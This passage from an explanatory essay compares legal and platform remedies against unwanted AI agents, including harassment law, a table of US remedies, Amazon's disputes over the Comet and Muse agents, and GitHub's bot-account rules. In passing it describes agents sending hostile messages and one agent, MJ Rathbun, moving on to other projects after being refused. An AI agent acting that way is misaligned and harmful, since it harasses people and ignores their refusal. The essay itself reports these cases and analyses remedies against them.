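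English harassment law offers individuals a more direct route. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), a former customer sued over months of bills and threatening letters for money she didn't owe. British Gas argued that a computer had generated the letters. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument because people had programmed the computer and were responsible for what it sent. The ruling was preliminary and allowed her claim to go to trial. Harassment requires at least two incidents and conduct much worse than a nuisance. A stream of hostile messages from one deployer's agents might qualify, even if different instances sent them, but a few polite requests for a review wouldn't.

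### Which remedies are realistic for whom?

The table compares three refusers under US law: a large retailer, a volunteer software project and a private person with her own website.

| Remedy | Large retailer | Volunteer project | Private person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the channel | Can block agents but may lose sales | Free on GitHub but shuts out newcomers | Can remove her contact form but not hide an address that is already public |
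| Network blocking | Yes, with staff to correct mistakes | Only on its own website | Only on her own website |
| Computer-access law | Uncertain, especially for agents in users' browsers | Unlikely for public pages | Unlikely for public pages |
| Contract | Yes, if users accepted its terms | Rarely, because contributors' agreement is with GitHub | Rarely, because visitors haven't agreed to anything |
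| Trespass | Only if agents strain its computers | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Email marketing law | Can complain to a regulator | Can complain to a regulator | Can complain to a regulator |

The courts have been slow even for Amazon, which had no order in force against Comet more than ten months after it sued Perplexity. When Meta declined Amazon's request to be removed from Muse, Amazon started blocking the agent. A volunteer project can't afford a lawsuit like the one against Perplexity, and the critic would spend more on an hour of a lawyer's time than she could recover for an unwanted email.

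GitHub's terms offer projects an easier remedy. They forbid accounts that bots register and make a human owner responsible for whatever an automated account does. A maintainer can therefore report an agent's account without knowing who runs it, and GitHub can suspend the account across the whole site, which no single project can do. A suspension would have stopped MJ Rathbun from moving on to other projects under the same name, at least until its deployer opened another account.
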